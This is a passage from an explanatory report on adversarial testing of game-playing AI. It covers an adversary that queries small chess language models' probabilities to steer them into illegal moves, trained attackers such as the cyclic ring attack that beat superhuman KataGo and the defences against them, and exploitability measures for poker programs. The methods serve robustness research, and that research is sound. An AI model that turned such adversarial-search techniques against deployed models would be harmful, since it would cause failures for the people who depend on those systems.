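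The drop from the first move to the whole line can be much smaller than in XiangqiBench. On 1,000 tactical chess puzzles, Bhaskar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was sound 82.5% of the time and its whole predicted line 66.9% of the time. So when the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound about 81% of the time. In xiangqi, the same model won at most 49% of the games it began with the reference move. Western chess is probably more familiar to the model. In the chess test, it also wrote both sides of the line, so it never had to answer a move it had not predicted.

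Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, scored a small chess model on both single positions and whole puzzles, counting equally good alternative moves as correct. On puzzles with mate in one, two or three, the model chose a correct move in 84.6% of positions and solved 74.5% of puzzles. If errors were independent at that rate, the model would solve about 72% of the puzzles, so compounding alone accounts for this gap. The gap is small because the puzzles need at most three moves.

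Even Gemini found the reference move less than half the time on XiangqiBench, so the benchmark is not really a case of a system that does nearly every step well. Stronger models now exist, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two led Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. Google has also released newer Gemini 4 models, one of which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls an impressive improvement. These models may well win more of the endgames, but to win 90% of mates in five against a defender that punishes every error, a model would have to get about 98% of its moves right.

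## Chess models steered into illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained small language models on records of chess games and tested whether an opponent could get them to make illegal moves. Unlike the engine that defended the xiangqi endgames, which played the same way against every model, each opponent chose its moves to make one particular model err.

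Each move by the model is a step, and a step is good if the move is legal, even if it is poor chess. The outcome is good if the model finishes the game without making an illegal move. The first illegal move ends the test, so the opponent can't punish it, and only compounding and steering can explain a failure.

### Models that never see the board

Each model receives only the list of moves so far, written as pairs of squares such as e2e4, and predicts the next move. It has to infer from the list where the pieces stand. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 86 million parameters and uses the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

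Three of the datasets consist of 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million games between people on Lichess. The researchers left out games in which the two sides made more than 150 moves in total.

Next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model, teaches the model to predict the move that a player actually made. In good games the model rarely sees illegal or bad moves, so it doesn't learn to distinguish them clearly. A different objective trains the model to give every legal move equal probability. The researchers used each objective with and without a board probe, a small classifier that predicts which piece is on each square from the model's internal activations.

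On 10,000 unseen games, the models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The models trained on 500,000 games did so 94.65% to 96.71% of the time.

### How the opponents choose their moves

Each test game began with ten moves copied from the model's training data. The opponent then played White, and the model played Black, always choosing the continuation it rated most probable. Every model faced each opponent from 1,000 openings. The opponent made only legal moves and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

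The strongest adversary looks one move ahead. It adds each of its legal moves a in turn to the list of moves so far, s, and has the model compute the probability of the possible replies. It then plays the move after which the most probable illegal reply has the highest probability. In symbols, it chooses the a that maximises

f(a) = max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b. Suppose the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 3% after a sensible move and 30% after a move that loses the queen. The adversary gives up the queen. If the model rates some legal reply above 30%, it plays that one, and the adversary tries again on its next turn.

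Balogh and Jelasity compared this adversary with four other opponents:

- The random mover plays any legal move.
- The model's-choice opponent plays the legal move that the model itself rates most probable, which keeps the game close to what the model would produce alone.
- The surprise opponent plays the legal move that the model rates least probable, in search of unusual positions.
- The probe opponent plays the legal move after which the board probe is most wrong about the position.

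### Separating compounding from steering

A model makes 70 moves in a game that runs from the end of the opening to the 150-move limit. If it plays a legal move 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, all 70 moves are legal with probability 0.999^70, or 93.2%, so accumulated errors alone would make it fail in 6.8% of games. The four models trained on 10 million random games played legal moves at about that rate, between 99.85% and 99.89% of the time. The strongest adversary got them to play an illegal move in 97% to 99% of its games against them.

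The random mover succeeded in 67% to 87% of its games against the same models, which is also far above 6.8%. Much of this is because many of the models break down once a game runs past 150 moves, the longest they saw in training, and random play often lasts that long. False declarations that the game is over also count as successes. Balogh and Jelasity report illegal moves separately, and those figures are fairer to compare with a legal-move rate.

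| Training objective (10 million random games) | Legal moves in the ordinary test | Failures predicted over 70 moves | Games with an illegal move: random mover | Games with an illegal move: strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.86% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 44.5% |
| Even spread over legal moves | 99.85% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 50.7% |
| Next token, with board probe | 99.85% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 45.2% |
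| Even spread, with board probe | 99.89% | 7.4% | 4.7% | 36.1% |

Compounding accounts for the random mover's results quite well, which makes sense because the ordinary test also used random games. The strongest adversary forced an illegal move four to eight times as often as the random mover did, and in fewer moves. Its games against the next-token model lasted an average of 51.5 moves after the opening, about half of them by the model. That is roughly one illegal move in 58, compared with about one in 700 in the ordinary test.

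In most of the adversary's other successes, the model falsely declared that the game was over. The models cannot have copied this error from their training data, since every random game in it ended according to the rules.

### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

The next-token model trained on 16 million human games made legal moves 99.85% of the time, while its counterpart trained on random games did so 99.86% of the time. Yet the strongest adversary steered the model trained on human games into an illegal move in about 38.5% of games from familiar openings, compared with 97.2% for its counterpart.

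Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model trained on human games seems safer because it keeps returning to familiar positions. It has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, so it gives high probability to far fewer moves. Its skill may also help by shortening games. Its games against the random mover lasted about 50 moves after the opening, half as long as its counterpart's, probably because it often delivered checkmate before it could make a mistake.

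To test their explanation, the researchers started games from random sequences of legal moves that were not in the training data.

| Opponent of the next-token model trained on human games | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversary | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random mover | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's-choice opponent | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
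| Surprise opponent | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Probe opponent | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The failure rate rises from 11% against the random mover to 38.5% against the strongest adversary. It rises to 49.5% against the random mover when games start after 60 random moves, so the starting position matters at least as much as the opponent. The 28.7% failure rate against the model's-choice opponent is a special case, since about three quarters of those failures were false endings and 70% of the human games in the training data stopped early, for example because a player resigned.

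The 86.4% figure overstates what an adversary could achieve in a real game, because an opponent cannot make the model play its half of a random opening. The 38.5% figure is a better guide. The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so some of the increase may come from the model having to follow more moves.

Much larger models at their lowest reasoning settings showed a similar pattern on Pleiss and colleagues' three kinds of position. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known openings, 8.2% of the positions after random moves and 51.6% of the random boards. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though these include some answers in invalid notation. Both models received the full position, so losing track of earlier moves cannot explain their errors.

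A specialised model can do much better in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model that also receives the full position. It made only legal moves in familiar positions. On five unfamiliar kinds, including shuffled starting positions, its legal-move rate was between 96.45% and 99.6%, and on boards with as many as 15 white knights it was 90.2%. But these rates come from fixed sets of positions, and an adversary could look for positions where the model fails.

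### What the weaker opponents missed

A tester who had only one of the four weaker opponents, and who accepted a failure rate below 20%, would have passed at least one model that the strongest adversary beat in more than a third of games. The model's-choice opponent succeeded in only 17.2% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, while the strongest adversary succeeded in 97.2%. The other three weaker opponents each succeeded in at most 11% of games from familiar openings against the next-token model trained on human games.

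Testing against a weak opponent can also rank models in the wrong order. The model trained on random games looked safer than the one trained on human games when both faced the model's-choice opponent (17.2% versus 28.7%), but it was much less safe against the strongest adversary.

Greater access to a model did not make an opponent stronger. The probe opponent used the model's internal activations, yet it was among the weakest. Misleading the probe was a poor way to mislead the model, probably because the models make little use of the board that the probe reads. In the next-token model trained jointly with a probe on 10 million random games, the probe identified nearly every square correctly in ordinary games, but the strongest adversary still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Only 5% of the illegal moves that the probe opponent provoked from this model would have been legal on the probe's version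 of the board.

Researchers encountered this problem earlier with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warned that a defence may do well against the usual attacks only because it makes its weaknesses harder for those attacks to find. They cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero by using a different kind of attack.

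Even ordinary competent play can expose errors that random play misses. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that simulate a game's rules so that a search program can plan its moves. One simulator lacked a rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of competent ones. It could get a perfect score on a test of random games, but a player that planned with it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with the 49.5% expected from an even match. In another game, 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games found no errors in a simulator, but the player that planned with it lost every game. Replacing one of those 2,000 games with a game by a competent player revealed the error.

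Even the strongest adversary's results can be improved on. Balogh and Jelasity tried a variant that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies, rather than the probability of the most likely one. From familiar openings, it succeeded in 48.1% of games against the next-token model trained on human games, about ten percentage points more than the original.

### Limits of the experiment

The main results come from one small architecture. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models of about the same size based on Meta's LLaMA design. All 48 models are available for download from the *chess-models* page on Hugging Face. The strongest adversary succeeded in 98% to 100% of games against the LLaMA models trained on 10 million random games, and in 65.9% against the next-token model trained on human games. The LLaMA models made most of their errors before move 150, so the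 breakdown in very long games cannot be the main explanation. The experiment does not show how well much larger models would resist such an adversary.

Illegal moves are also unusually easy to prevent, because a simple program can check every move and reject the illegal ones. This makes chess useful for the experiment, since the researchers could identify every illegal move with certainty.

On every turn, the strongest adversary needs to query the model's probabilities for many possible continuations, much as attackers of Go programs need to run the network they attack. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this took about 29 seconds per game on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about one second for the random mover. An opponent who saw only the model's moves could not use the method directly. But an attacker with a copy of the model could prepare a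 game in advance, and a model that always plays its most probable continuation would repeat its error from the same position. Adding randomness prevents exact repeats but does not remove the weakness. When the next-token model trained on human games sampled from its four most probable options for each part of a move, the strongest adversary's success rate from familiar openings rose to 65.4%.

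## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trained attacker

Perhaps unsurprisingly, small chess models that were never shown a board break under attack. Go programs are a harder test because the best of them have played better than any human for years.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group.

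David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It learned by self-play, playing more than 50 million games against itself and training on the results. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and how likely KataGo is to win. During a game, KataGo also searches by following promising lines of play and running the network on the positions they lead to. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger.

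Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its rating more than 600 Elo points above the top human player's, so the best human would win at most about 3% of games.

### Training against a frozen copy

The attacker is the same type of program as KataGo but has a much smaller network, with about 1 million parameters compared with KataGo's 47 million. It started with random parameters, played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Training rewarded it for beating this one opponent, so the strategy it learned is closer to a best response to KataGo than to good Go in general.

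In self-play, a program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. The attacker's search instead predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, so the attacker needed access to that network. The prediction leaves out KataGo's own search, which would take a lot of computation to simulate, so the attacker tends to underestimate KataGo.

An untrained attacker loses every game against a superhuman program and learns little. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo that played without search. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games, and later raised that threshold to three quarters. By the end of training, the attacker was playing against KataGo with 131,072 search visits per move.

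A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker trained this way got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power and won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. But it won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits of search, and a simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

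Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), which they estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's total more carefully at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%.

### The ring

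The second attacker's method is called the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, which the attacker gradually encloses from outside. If KataGo neither captures the stones inside nor breaks out, the ring runs out of liberties and the attacker captures the whole ring.

An expert on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began to enclose the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, until it played elsewhere on move 189. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

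KataGo, playing Black, made 95 of the first 189 moves. If the expert is right, only the last of these changed the result, so about 99% of them were not blunders. This count is generous because it leaves out that KataGo ignored the danger for more than a hundred moves while it still had time to respond.

Grading the moves with KataGo's own evaluations would be even more misleading. In games that the attacker won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The losing move usually comes several moves earlier. A per-step score based on those estimates would rate the losing move as sound and might mark a later move as the mistake, when the game was already lost. The chess move scores described earlier could have the same problem if the engine that grades the moves misjudges the same positions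 as the player.

### Results against KataGo and other opponents

The attacker used 600 visits per move in these tests, and KataGo played without the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. To finish in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the two largest searches on many parallel threads, which makes KataGo weaker for a given number of visits. Search may therefore help somewhat more than the table shows. The last row is based on 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

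KataGo won some games because the attacker played poorly. At 1 million visits, the attacker lost nine of 50 games, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Given a better model of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Without these five mistakes, it would have won 46 games, or 92%.

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the same attacker. On a public server, the attacker played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank, though it was at some disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. The results still form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. Ratings put players in a single order, so they cannot represent this cycle.

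The attacker wins mostly by steering almost every game into one rare kind of position. Ordinary mistakes explain little of the result, because KataGo makes very few against a beginner-level player, and such a player punishes very few of them.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was not the team's own, the strongest available on the same public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other top programs.

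The trained attacker itself transferred less well. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that are probably superhuman. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat programs this strong, and the attacker was predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponents'.

### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. As it specialised, its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

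Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives the results for the new attackers they trained. The compute share is an attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defence | New attack | Compute share | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
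| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Atari | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Stalling | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
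| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

#### Hand-made positions

Wu kept adding positions as players found new forms of the attack, until a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from special positions. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat the December 2023 network in two ways.

One used another form of the cyclic attack. The other used the gift attack, which does not involve rings. It relies on a Go rule that forbids recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed dead therefore survives, and KataGo loses the game. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

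In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds an unusually large ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They started from the attacker that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and used 293 more GPU-days, compared with the 41,511 that KataGo's training had used by then.

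Pelrine tried to reproduce these attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits for the cyclic attack first trained against that network. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence automates the contest between Wu and the researchers. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

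With 16 visits or more, each new defender usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, though it still lost a few percent of games to opponents that played very bad Go. The added protection also came with somewhat weaker ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

The ninth attacker, which the defender had not trained against, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still attacked a ring, but with a smaller group inside. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation more or less separately, whereas a person who could defend against one of the nine attackers could almost certainly defend against all of them.

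Tseng and colleagues also tested the final defender against two attackers that they trained separately from the rounds. Both found new versions of the cyclic attack. A stone is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move. The atari attack leaves many of its own stones in atari around a long ring of KataGo's stones, then threatens to cut the ring at one point. KataGo could escape by capturing one of the exposed stones, but it repairs the cut instead, which uses up the ring's own liberties, and the attacker captures the ring. The stalling attack begins by passing for several moves, and it depends partly on a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply to win at once.

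#### A vision transformer

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the top humans. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

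The original attacker beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it had trained only against convolutional networks. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

### Attacker compute and victim search as measures

When Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by an attacker's training, they count the least computing power needed to train an attacker to a given win rate, if it uses no more computing power per move than the defender. For a win rate of 50%, this can never exceed the computing power needed to train the defender, because a program wins half of its games against an identical copy. The measure makes sense only when the defender's weights are secret, because an attacker that had them could copy them and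 would need no training.

The compute used to train a successful attacker is only an upper limit on the compute needed, since another attacker might succeed with less. This limit can be quite loose. One cyclic attacker trained for 1,098 GPU-days, mostly against KataGo networks from the second half of 2023, and won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The attacker with the larger ring trained for only 293 GPU-days, against a later network, and won 35% against the December 2023 network at the same setting. Tseng and colleagues think the first attacker probably happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was difficult to improve.

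The transformer's 467% is misleading. Most of the attacker's total is the 2,223 GPU-days spent on the original attacker, and the additional training took 409. The transformer itself had trained for only 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of the original KataGo's total, so the percentage alone would make a barely trained program look like the most robust in the table. The additional 409 GPU-days are a fairer figure, but they are still 73% of the transformer's own training, so this experiment does not show that attacking the transformer took little compute.

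Another measure is how quickly a defender's results improve as it searches more. Nearly every program plays better with more search, so Tseng and colleagues compare the defender's improvement against an attacker with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. As the defender searched more, the strongest cyclic attackers kept winning for longer than such a copy would, while the gift, atari and stalling attacks weakened much faster. Those last three attackers used 600 visits against the defender's 512, but the extra search doesn't fully explain their wins, because they still won between 13% and 29% of games with no search of their own.

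In a third, hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer chooses when an ordinary human player takes over from the program. If the human would then reliably win games that the program loses, the program is not robust by human standards. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to give the gift.

### What the defences achieved

The defences did increase the compute needed to train a successful attacker. An attacker trained for 1,206 GPU-days won 94% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues guessed that reaching 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. That estimate may have been too high, since the attacker with the larger ring won 75% of games against a newer network after far less training, although the two networks have different designs.

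More search also protected the defended programs better than it had protected the original. The atari attack won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its training had stalled by then. Using 4,096 visits is practical for many purposes, so a defence that leaves only attacks of this kind would be useful. However, the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games against the same defender at 65,536 visits, even though it had never trained against more than 512.

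Training a defender to block attacks it has already seen takes far less compute than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the defender used 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers used 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. An attacker needs only one attack that the defender has missed, so for now the attacker still has the advantage.

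### Possible explanations

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes Wu's theory that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups of stones that branch but don't form loops. In a ring, a method that passes information from stone to stone comes back to where it started and might, for example, count some liberties twice.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues found similar jumps in the estimates of KataGo's convolutional networks after changes that broke a ring but otherwise barely affected the position.

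The transformer has the same weakness as the convolutional neural networks (CNNs), so convolution cannot be necessary for it. Convolution had seemed a likely cause because a network that works from small neighbourhoods might learn to count liberties locally. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers write that the transformer result "rules out CNN backbones as the root cause". Convolution could still make the weakness worse. A CNN that they trained in the same way as the transformer became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust. A much deeper transformer might also avoid the problem, though the error on such a small board makes lack of depth a less convincing explanation.

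Self-play is the most likely remaining cause. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only the positions that two copies of the same program tend to reach. Large rings are normally very rare, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. Wu's 0.08% worked against the original attacker, which fits this explanation. But a lack of rings in the training data can't be the only cause, because later networks trained on many rings and still misjudged slightly different ones.

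The transformer also learned by self-play, so the transformer experiment cannot confirm that self-play causes the weakness, which could come from deep learning more generally. Testing this would require a strong Go program trained in some other way, for example against a varied population of opponents. Longer training by self-play does not seem to help, since both the transformer and the convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger.

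Limited search is a separate explanation, and the transformer result does not affect it. A search can correct a wrong evaluation if it goes deep enough to reach the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and went back to the last position in each where KataGo could still win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions after searching 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight.

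The final attacker had trained against much deeper searches, and its attacks were harder to spot. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

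This difference in timing probably explains why some attacks fade with search and others do not. In a cyclic attack, the losing move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can delay the capture beyond the search's depth. In the gift attack, that gap is short and fixed. The gift attack also requires KataGo to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to reach what follows, which becomes harder to achieve as the number of visits rises.

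### Networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo had already begun to release stronger and larger networks that month, but the researchers left them out because their software would have needed more work to run them.

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, though the playing engine could not yet use them. Later in 2026, the Go analysis service AI Sensei announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network.

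There seems to be no published test of any 2025 or 2026 KataGo network, transformer or otherwise, against a newly trained attacker. These networks may resist the known attacks well if Wu has kept the special positions in their training. AI Sensei reports that they misread complicated fights less often, which is encouraging for people who use KataGo to study their games. But the KataGo of 2022 also read ordinary fights better than any professional and was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

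## Poker programs and the worst-case opponent

The attacker trained against KataGo showed that KataGo can lose, but not how much a worst-case opponent would win. Researchers can calculate that amount exactly in small games, and it is a standard measure of quality for poker programs.

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, including how often to choose each action in each situation. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player would gain by changing only their own. In two-player games where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

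Write u(s, t) for the average winnings of strategy s against strategy t, and v for the value of the game. Then

exploitability of s = v − min u(s, t), taken over all opposing strategies t.

The minimum is what s earns against a best response. If the players take turns in each seat, as in poker, v is zero, so the exploitability of s is the average amount a best response wins from it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1.

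| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Mixing these replies only averages their payoffs, so always playing paper is the best response. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. It would be 1 for a player who always chose rock and zero for one who chose each option a third of the time.

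None of this player's choices is a blunder, because rock is as good as paper or scissors against an equilibrium opponent. The only weakness is how often the player chooses it. Poker players can have the same problem, for example if they bluff too often. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests opponents of this kind in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. Their strategies differ a little from equilibrium at every decision and contain no single blunder to look for, but a best response still wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from them.

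### Results between programs

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, share up to five public ones, and can bet any number of their chips in each of four betting rounds. The version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Researchers could therefore compare programs only by having them play each other.

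The unit in these matches is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. The top three programs of 2016 finished very close together. Slumbot lost 12 units per hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 per hand to the other two.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, object that tournament results only compare programs with one another and can depend on small details of the tournament, such as a cap on winnings. Results can also form a cycle, as they did among KataGo, its attacker and human players. The leading programs all worked in much the same way, so they may have shared weaknesses that none of them was built to look for.

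A match against a strong opponent can greatly understate how much a player could lose to a worst-case one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard learning method to train a player for Leduc poker, a small game. It lost 0.72 chips per hand to a near-equilibrium strategy. A best response would have won 2.39 chips per hand from it, slightly more than from a player who acts at random.

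### A lower bound from local best response

Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, plays against a program and looks for the most profitable action at each turn. It needs the program's strategy, meaning the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand.

The method starts by assigning equal probability to every hand the program could hold, which means all 1,326 two-card hands except those that contain a known card. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It then estimates the value of each action it could take, assuming that neither player will bet again after the program's reply.

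If there is no bet to call, the estimated value of betting b chips is

F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + b) − (1 − W) × b],

where F is the chance that the program folds and W is the chance of winning if it calls.

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the method would win 40% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking (declining to bet) is then worth 4 chips. If the program would fold half its possible hands to a bet of 10, and the method would beat 30% of the rest, betting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips. The method therefore bets, even though it would usually lose if the program called.

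The method's winnings are a valid lower bound on exploitability even when the estimates are wrong. The method plays legal poker without seeing the program's cards, so it is one of the opposing strategies in the formula for exploitability, and a best response must win at least as much. The only remaining uncertainty is the luck of the cards, which Lisý and Bowling reduced by playing 50,000 deals from both seats.

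Local best response bets too early because it looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls and has 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. The chance is that high in half of the hands, and the bet then wins three times in four, so it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, and 49 when the researchers made it check or call in the first two rounds. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) still uses the method with this delay, because the delay gives the opponent more time to make mistakes.

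### What the competition programs lost

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1, and two versions of Hyperborean, a University of Alberta program from earlier competitions. They also tested Full Cards, which was built differently. Schmid reports the same test for DeepStack, a later program he helped develop. The table gives the method's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Fold or call only | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, in the last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds |
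|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, an average of 750 units per hand. Each of the four competition programs lost at least four times that much in its worst result. These losses were also more than 100 times the margins that separated the leading programs in 2016.

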